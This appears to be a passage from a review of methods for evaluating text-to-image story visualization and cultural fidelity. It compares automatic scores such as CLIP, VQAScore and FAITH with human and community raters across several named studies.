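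Gao and colleagues also object that CLIP similarity has no common scale across texts. They argue that a similarity of 0.6 might be excellent for a short, vague sentence, while a detailed description might need 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, since the averages they measured were all close to 0.2. They remove this problem of scale by also ranking each generated picture against the 100 pictures in the test set that are most similar to the text. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, and tenth place 1/10. Even the original film frames averaged only 0.159, about what a picture would get by coming sixth every time. Frames from other films often matched the text better, so a low rank doesn't show that a picture is wrong for its story.

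The benchmark's other measures are based on a vision-language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, scored as in VQAScore. The alignment questions cover whether each picture contains or implies the linked phrases and has the right characters, time of day and location. A separate question asks for the number of characters. The consistency questions cover whether several pictures, shown to the model together, share a style, a character or a location.

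The experts also rated 100 stories from 1 to 5. The table compares two image models with the original film frames. For both models, a language model wrote the annotations for each scene in advance. The middle column shows the average of the three consistency measures.

| Pictures | CLIP similarity to text | Consistency questions | Content consistency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLDM | 0.204 | 0.70 | 2.49 |
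| MM-Interleaved | 0.198 | 0.81 | 4.03 |
| Film frames | 0.208 | 0.87 | 4.82 |

CLIP similarity gives ARLDM and real film frames nearly the same score and ranks ARLDM above MM-Interleaved, whereas the consistency questions rank them in the same order as people do. Gao and colleagues found that their question-based measures correlated better overall with people's ratings than CLIP similarity. The film frames probably contributed to this result, because people rated them far higher on every question, and any measure that scores them above the generated images gets a higher correlation.

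The measures are less sensitive to faces than people are. MM-Interleaved scored modestly lower than the film frames on character consistency (0.678 against 0.780), but people rated it much lower (2.95 against 4.72). The film frames' score is surprisingly low, since the same actor normally plays a character throughout. Some of the shortfall must come from wrong labels or the vision-language model's mistakes.

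Each question concerns either a single picture or something a group of pictures has in common, so the three-part funeral story would get the same result in any order. The commonsense links come closest to covering cause and motive, since a sad face can count as implying bad news, but the questions don't check whether the news came before the sadness.

### One picture that implies a story

In *Generating Storytelling Images with Rich Chains-of-Reasoning*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) study single pictures that let a viewer infer a whole story. They model these pictures on *Cookie Theft*, a drawing that clinicians have used for more than 50 years to test people's language. A boy on a wobbly stool reaches for a cookie jar while his sister holds a finger to her lips. Behind them, their mother washes dishes and doesn't notice that the sink is overflowing.

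The paper describes such a picture as a set of clues c₁ to cₙ that together support a conclusion K:

(c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ) ⇒ K

Its second example is a magazine cover that shows a couple in a traffic jam near a stadium. A billboard says "FOOTBALL 2PM", the man holds two tickets, and the dashboard clock shows 2:25. A viewer has to combine these clues to conclude that the couple are missing a match they had planned to watch. Without the tickets, for example, they might just be driving past.

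To generate new pictures of this kind, Song and colleagues used a language model to invent a scene and an image model to draw it. To measure text-image alignment, they used GPT-4.1 to extract key points from the written story in seven categories: time, location, the characters' roles, their relationships, events, causes and states of mind. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each point was clearly visible in the picture or could reasonably be inferred from it.

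The judge agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 73.7% of 209 key points. That is accurate enough to reveal large differences between image models, but not to check one picture in detail. If a story has ten key points and the errors are independent, the judge gets all ten right only about 5% of the time. The 73.7% figure also doesn't show whether the judge mostly missed clues or accepted ones that weren't there.

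On this measure, GPT-image-1 did clearly better than the older DALL·E 3, especially on characters, relationships, events and causes. In one story, GPT-image-1 correctly wrote a shop sign offering free strawberries with every purchase of strawberries, while DALL·E 3 did not. Small errors like this can leave everything else in the scene unexplained.

A picture can match its story and still give viewers little to infer, so the researchers also measured how rich the inferences were. GPT-4o described what it found in each picture under the same seven categories, and BERT, a small language model trained for this task, scored the descriptions. Three people also rated the pictures, with high agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.889, where 1 is perfect). The table gives both results out of 100. Each generated set has 30 pictures, and the illustrators' set has 48.

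| Who wrote the story | Who drew it | Automatic score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human illustrators | Human illustrators | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-image-1 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-image-1 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to prefer GPT-4.1's stories | GPT-image-1 | 68.9 | 58.9 |

The small Llama model's pictures scored more than 11 points higher than the illustrators' on the automatic measure, but almost 8 points lower when people judged them. The model's pictures also had the most clues, with an average of 9.83 compared with 8.83 for the illustrators. The automatic score may rise with the number of clues even when they don't belong together, but there were too few pictures to establish the cause.

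### Whether viewers put the clues together

Suppose an image model draws the traffic jam with the billboard, the stadium, the tickets and the clock, but the clock shows 1:25. The couple now has 35 minutes to reach the stadium, so the woman's frown makes no sense. The image still gets full marks on a checklist that covers only whether each object is present. Adding the exact time to the checklist would fix this case, but somebody has to know in advance that the time matters.

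Song and colleagues' checklist partly avoids the problem because some of its key points are conclusions, such as why a character is upset. But the judge model is given the conclusion before the picture. It only has to check whether the picture supports the claim that the couple is late, whereas an ordinary viewer has to think of that explanation unaided. The model can therefore accept a connection that few viewers would make.

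*KathaTrace* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) tested what people understand from a story's pictures without its text. The benchmark has 5,000 five-scene stories from *Aesop's Fables* and two Indian collections, the *Panchatantra* and the *Kathasaritsagara*. The questions concern the links between neighbouring scenes: what happened, why, in what order, with what result, how the characters felt and what the moral is. In one story, a poor man finds treasure, shares it and earns respect for his honesty. Without the picture of him sharing it, the others still look coherent, but the story seems to be about wealth or luck.

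For 400 of the stories, at least three people answered each question in each of three conditions. They could also say the answer was unclear.

| What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The story text | 84.7% |
| The pictures | 68.9% |
| Both | 88.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is 15.8 points, so people recovered nearly a fifth less from the pictures than from the text. Some may have recognized a fable and answered from memory, in which case the loss would be larger for an unfamiliar story. When people picked the moral from a fixed set of 12, the intended moral was their first choice 46.5% of the time and among their first three 90.0% of the time. The intended moral can be hard to single out because many pictures of honesty also suit a related idea, such as generosity.

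Vision-language models answered the same questions for a larger comparison. Of the image generators whose settings the researchers could control, Story-Iter had the highest visual quality rating, 4.18 out of 5. The vision-language models answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the text of its stories but only 46.1% from its pictures. These models judge more harshly than people do and agreed with the majority human answer 77.1% of the time, so the gap is more useful for comparing generators than for estimating what readers would miss.

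The largest improvement came from planning. With FLUX as the image model, replacing a direct prompt with a plan that spelled out the links between scenes reduced the gap from 35.2 to 24.0 points. Changing the image model while keeping the plan reduced it by only 4.1 points on average. If a plan leaves out the event that connects the scenes, a per-picture average misses the failure, because the image model can still draw every caption correctly.

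Murthy and colleagues also compared their method with versions of TIFA and DSG extended to several pictures. The correlation with people's judgments was 0.52 for the TIFA version, 0.58 for the DSG version and 0.71 for the full method. So questions about causes and consequences seem to capture something that questions about objects and attributes miss. The test may favour the new method somewhat, since the same researchers designed it and collected the human judgments.

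Asking people for an overall rating instead doesn't give a reliable standard. In the same study, people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for coherence, emotional expression and how well they conveyed the moral, and agreement between raters (Krippendorff's α) was close to zero for all three. The ratings varied by about a point around averages of 3.2 to 3.7, which leaves plenty of room for real disagreement, though the paper attributes the low α to ratings clustered near the top of the scale. *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (2025) also found lower agreement when raters gave one mark to a whole story than when they marked each scene.

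### Retelling the story from the pictures

In a retelling test, someone who has seen only the pictures tells the story, and their version is compared with the original. The questions in *KathaTrace* come close to this, but each one hints at what is important. For example, a question about why the villagers respect the man reveals that they do, which a viewer in a free retelling would have to notice without being told.

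Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LogiStory*, built an automatic version. One model describes the picture sequence in words. A language model receives this description and a list of the characters, and writes the story it infers. A program then measures how similar that story is in meaning to the original. The benchmark has 60 stories, and it also lists the important events in each, with weights that add up to 1. A judge marks how clearly the pictures show each event, and the score for cause and effect is

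causal score = sum of (event's mark × event's weight)

In one fable, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a pitcher until it can reach the water. Suppose the thirsty crow has a weight of 0.2, the rising water 0.5 and the drink 0.3, and their pictures score 5, 1 and 5 out of 5. The causal score is 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, while a plain average would be 3.7. The missing step lowers the causal score more because the rest of the story depends on it.

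Thirty people rated stories from nine systems. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.978 between their ratings and the causal score, and 0.909 between their ratings and the retelling score. With only nine systems, the true value for retelling could plausibly range from about 0.62 to 0.98. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between four weak systems and five stronger ones. Among the stronger ones, Flux had a higher retelling score than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.69 to 0.65), but people rated Gemini's stories easier to follow (3.58 to 3.20).

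The human ratings also don't show what the pictures convey by themselves, because the raters had the full story text beside them, which could act as a caption. The automatic retelling has a similar weakness, because three fifths of the stories are well-known classics. A language model given three pigs and a wolf as the characters can retell the story with little information from the pictures. This may be one reason even the weakest system scored 0.54. Running the test with the list of characters and no description would show how much of the score comes from memory.

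Comparing two stories is also difficult. In *Not (yet) the whole story*, Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) studied the opposite task, in which models write stories for a sequence of photographs. The best models came close to human writers on automatic measures of coherence, repetition and connection to the pictures, but people still clearly preferred the human stories. They also point out that the same pictures can support several stories. If a retelling differs from the original, the pictures may have left something out, or the retelling may be another reasonable interpretation.

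None of these studies had people retell a story freely from the pictures alone. For the dim room with two places laid, half the viewers might write about a widow and half about a guest who is late. The stories' average similarity to the prompt would not show this split, but a researcher could find it by counting the stories that mention a death.

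## Cultural insiders and people in distress as judges

A black coat over an empty chair suggests mourning to most European viewers, but Hindu mourners in India traditionally wear white. A rater may therefore need to know a culture to judge whether a picture conveys grief. Even a rater who knows the culture can't tell whose chair the writer of a funeral prompt had in mind. Researchers who study cultural meaning recruit raters from the country the picture should show. Those who study private feelings can ask the person who described the feelings whether the picture matches them.

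### Games, meals and funerals in 16 countries

In an early test described in *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that people rated 78% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for everyday captions 3 or higher, but only 57% of its pictures for captions with Chinese themes. The Chinese-themed captions were also nearly three times as long, so culture may explain only part of the gap.

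*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tests image models on social activities, which look different from country to country. Its benchmark covers 576 activities in 16 countries, including games, dances, greetings, meals, weddings and funerals. Six models generated more than 19,000 pictures from short prompts such as "A photorealistic photo of [activity] in [country]". One activity is the "elephant ant man game", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors. A faithful picture shows people making hand signs, but CLIPScore was higher for a picture with elephants in it.

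The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and matched their nationality to the country in the prompt. Two people rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the activity in their country. This gave 796 ratings from 11 countries, mostly of pictures by three of the image models. The common alignment scores correlated with these ratings at 0.15 at most.

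The paper's own measure, FAITH, starts from a checklist. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write short descriptions of what a picture of the activity should contain, covering background, clothing, objects, actions and layout. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and mistakes. A vision-language model describes the generated picture under the same headings, and a program uses embeddings to match the two lists. Coverage is the share of expected items found in the picture, and invention is the share of the picture's items that match nothing on the checklist. (The paper calls them alignment and hallucination.) To measure exaggeration, a language model lists stereotypes of the country, such as cuckoo clocks for a German meal. VQAScore then estimates how much more strongly the picture matches any of them than real photographs do. The three parts count equally:

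FAITH = [coverage + (1 − invention) + (1 − exaggeration)] / 3

Suppose the picture of the hand game has a coverage of 0.4, an invention of 0.5 and an exaggeration of 0.05, and the picture with elephants has 0.2, 0.7 and 0.10. These figures are invented. The scores are

hand game: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.62

elephants: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.47

Coverage is usually low even for good pictures, because the checklist includes alternatives. A family in Iran might eat at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh, and one picture can't show both.

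The table gives Spearman's ρ with the raters' judgements of faithfulness. "Asked directly" means that the model answered the same question as the raters.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| CLIPScore | about 0 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3, asked directly | 0.20 |
| FAITH with Qwen2.5-VL | 0.42 |
| FAITH with InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.48 |
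| Another person | 0.58 |

Most of FAITH's lead comes from the checklist. Coverage alone reached 0.39 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.41 with InternVL3, and the two penalties together raised these figures by only 0.03 and 0.06. GPT-4o, which helped write the checklists, did as well as FAITH without a checklist. FAITH therefore seems to pass a strong model's cultural knowledge to a weaker model, much as Gemini's graphs helped small judge models with symbolic art. FAITH's advantage over asking GPT-4o is that it lists what is missing or out of place.

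The penalties also depend on the language models' training data. If a particular dance step is missing from that data, a picture that shows it correctly is penalized as if the step were made up. People also find exaggeration hard to judge, since two raters' answers to that question correlated at only 0.34.

All six image models had higher FAITH scores for the United States and four European countries than for the other 11, by four or five points out of 100. Better checklists for the richer countries could have caused this, but the human ratings showed a gap in the same direction. The sample is large enough to show that the common scores did badly overall, but about 36 rating forms per country are too few to rank individual countries with confidence. Raters from the matching country also may not know a particular regional game.

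### Expectations that the prompt leaves out

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked raters to separate what a prompt states from what people in the culture depicted would expect anyway. For the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is an explicit expectation, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit ones.

GPT-4o wrote the prompts from an educational guide to cultural customs, and three people from each country checked them. The final 983 prompts cover family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Four image models produced 3,637 pictures, and three people rated each one. Raters had to be born in the country, hold its nationality and have spent most of their childhood there. They also had to still live there, except for raters from China, where this rule would have left too few people.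 Each country had at least 25 raters.

Raters gave less than full marks for alignment 44% of the time. Of these lower ratings, 50.3% concerned only explicit expectations, 31.2% only implicit ones and 17.9% both. The paper's reported failure rates of 68% for explicit and 49% for implicit expectations are shares of these lower ratings. As shares of all ratings, they are about 30% and 22%.

Recognizing that an image lacks something the prompt explicitly asked for can also require cultural knowledge. For a prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, raters objected that the food was baozi, a kind of steamed bun that an outsider might have accepted as dumplings. In Japan and Iran, most complaints were about things the prompt hadn't mentioned, while in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds were about things it had.

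UnifiedReward, the best score, correlated at 0.31 with people's alignment ratings. VIEScore reached 0.30, and TIFA and CLIPScore did worse. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.38, but if their errors are independent, a score could still reach about 0.62, the square root of 0.38.

VIEScore's explanations also differed from the raters'. Four language models graded how well its explanations matched the raters' complaints, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the raters' guidelines raised its correlation only to 0.32. General training in judging images seems to matter more. UnifiedReward, whose training did not focus on culture, reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from. This makes sense if many of the failures were ordinary mismatches with the prompt.

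Raters disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. Two Chinese raters objected that the porridge in one picture was not the kind eaten at the Laba Festival, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. Raters over 45 also gave lower scores, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.75 among those aged 18 to 24. The study supports conclusions about what online raters in these countries noticed, but not about every region, religion or generation. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a country is only a rough substitute for a culture.

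### Who writes the checklist

In *Culture in Action*, raters marked 90% of the checklist items as correct, and only 26 of 378 reported that something was missing. But approving a finished list is easier than writing one. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) drew its criteria from the people concerned. In hour-long workshops, ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala discussed pictures of objects they knew well, such as a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat. The researchers turned their comments into short lists of yes-or-no criteria.

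GPT-4o's own list of requirements for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, included a display "for visual feedback", which a blind user couldn't see. The blind participants cared whether someone could use the device. Many real notetakers have an ordinary keyboard, but the participants also preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading by touch. A survey of real devices would not have revealed this preference.

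Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and the researchers left the most disputed criteria out of the lists. The lists matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the pictures, but they came from the same discussions. Johnson and colleagues warn that keeping only what people agree on can reproduce the dominant view within a community.

GPT-4o also applied the lists less reliably than its agreement rates suggest. Its judgments matched a researcher's on 78% to 88% of new pictures, depending on the object, but few pictures met every criterion. Only 8% of the notetaker pictures did, so a program that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher 92% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worse than such a program on four of the six objects.

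A checklist can also encourage stereotypes even when every item on it is accurate. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 37 people in Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka wrote prompts about their own surroundings and discussed the results. A Pakistani participant complained that every man in the pictures had a beard. Many Pakistani men do, so no single picture was wrong, but together they repeated a Western stereotype. Scoring one picture at a time can't detect this. Other participants disagreed about whether pictures of women in traditional dress represented the country well or made it look backward. Some could tell a picture was wrong but could only say "there's a vibe", which would be difficult to put on a checklist.

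*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* trains a judge model for each of three communities: blind people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people of short stature in the United States. Each model learns from one person's overall ratings instead of a checklist, and a community organization chose that person to represent the community. On new pictures, Kendall's τ between the trained judges and these representatives was 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13 for CLIPScore. The trained judges also did significantly better than the same model without this training. They outperformed LLaVAScore, which uses a general-purpose vision-language model to rate how well an image matches its text, by a smaller margin that was not statistically significant after correction for testing three communities. The representatives' ratings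 have some authority because they had first worked with their communities to agree on how they wanted to appear. However, one person's ratings can't show where members still disagree.

### Pictures of a person's own distress

He and Qian (2025), in *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models...*, worked with 20 Chinese students at British universities who had experienced mental distress in the UK. A linguist interviewed them in Chinese and chose five descriptions from each interview. One student compared a group of friends to little rabbits huddled on a haystack in the cold, chattering about how they had been hurt.

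GPT-4o expanded each of the 100 descriptions four times, once with a basic instruction and once each in the role of an illustrator, a photographer and a creative artist. It then drew a picture from each expanded text. The students rated how much the 400 pictures made from their own descriptions would help them express their feelings to others, choosing 0 (not helpful), 2 (slightly helpful), 4 (helpful) or 6 (very helpful).

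| Prompt style | Average helpfulness | Chosen as best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | 2.84 | 31% |
| Basic | 2.52 | 27% |
| Creative artist | 2.18 | 20% |
| Photographer | 2.10 | 22% |

The overall average was 2.4, a little better than "slightly helpful". The illustrator style came first on both measures, but its lead in the choices is weak evidence that it is better. If all four styles were equally good, 100 independent choices would split at least this unevenly about 40% of the time.

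He and Qian also computed a similarity score from the embeddings of BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The score's correlation with helpfulness was almost zero (Spearman's ρ = 0.03, Kendall's τ = 0.02). If the 400 ratings were independent, the true value of ρ could plausibly lie between about −0.07 and 0.13. The ratings come from only 20 people, so the real uncertainty is greater, but a strong relationship in this set of pictures is unlikely.

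This is good evidence against using the similarity score to predict which pictures will help someone. It is much weaker evidence about whether the score measures text-image alignment, because nobody asked the students whether the pictures matched the text. A picture can show the rabbits, the haystack and the cold exactly as described and still be too cute to help someone talk about being hurt.

The comparison also didn't test whether the picture matched the student's words, because BLIP-2 compared each picture with GPT-4o's expanded version of those words. If GPT-4o misunderstood the feeling but drew its own text accurately, the similarity would be high even though the picture was useless. Each of the 400 pictures also had its own expanded text, which alone would weaken the correlation if BLIP-2's scores, like CLIPScore's, lack a common scale across texts.

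Helpfulness is still related to what the students meant, since in their comments they most often explained high ratings by saying that the picture fitted their emotions, thoughts or sense of themselves. A fairer test would compare the pictures with the original descriptions and measure separately whether each picture shows what the student described, conveys the feeling, and would help in a conversation. Measuring the last of these would also require a listener. No counsellor or friend looked at these pictures, so the study doesn't show whether anyone else would have understood them.

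### Checking a private intent

Many people share a cultural expectation, so researchers can write it down, show it to others from the same culture and measure how far they agree. They can't check one person's private intent this way. In *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025), a participant asked for "wistful contemplation" and got what he called "generic sadness". If a second rater had accepted the picture, that would show how it affects other people, but not that the participant was wrong about whether it matched the feeling he had in mind.

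Authors aren't perfect judges of their earlier intent, though. *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) reports that people with only loose expectations could adopt the model's interpretation after seeing the picture. A mismatch can also be useful. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), which made pictures from people's own records and journals, 12 participants said pictures that didn't seem to fit had led them to see their experiences differently. A high rating from the author may therefore mean that the picture matched the intent, changed it or was valuable for another reason. Researchers can separate these cases better if they ask authors to describe the intended feeling in detail before showing them any pictures.

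Recruitment also matters differently for the two kinds of judges. Twenty Chinese students, only one of them a man, can't represent everyone in distress, and the illustrator style might do worse with another group or another image model. But each student is the right person to ask about their own five descriptions, and adding more raters wouldn't improve on that. One person's answer is much weaker evidence of a cultural expectation, even if that person meets every recruitment rule, because the expectation also depends on what other people in the culture expect.
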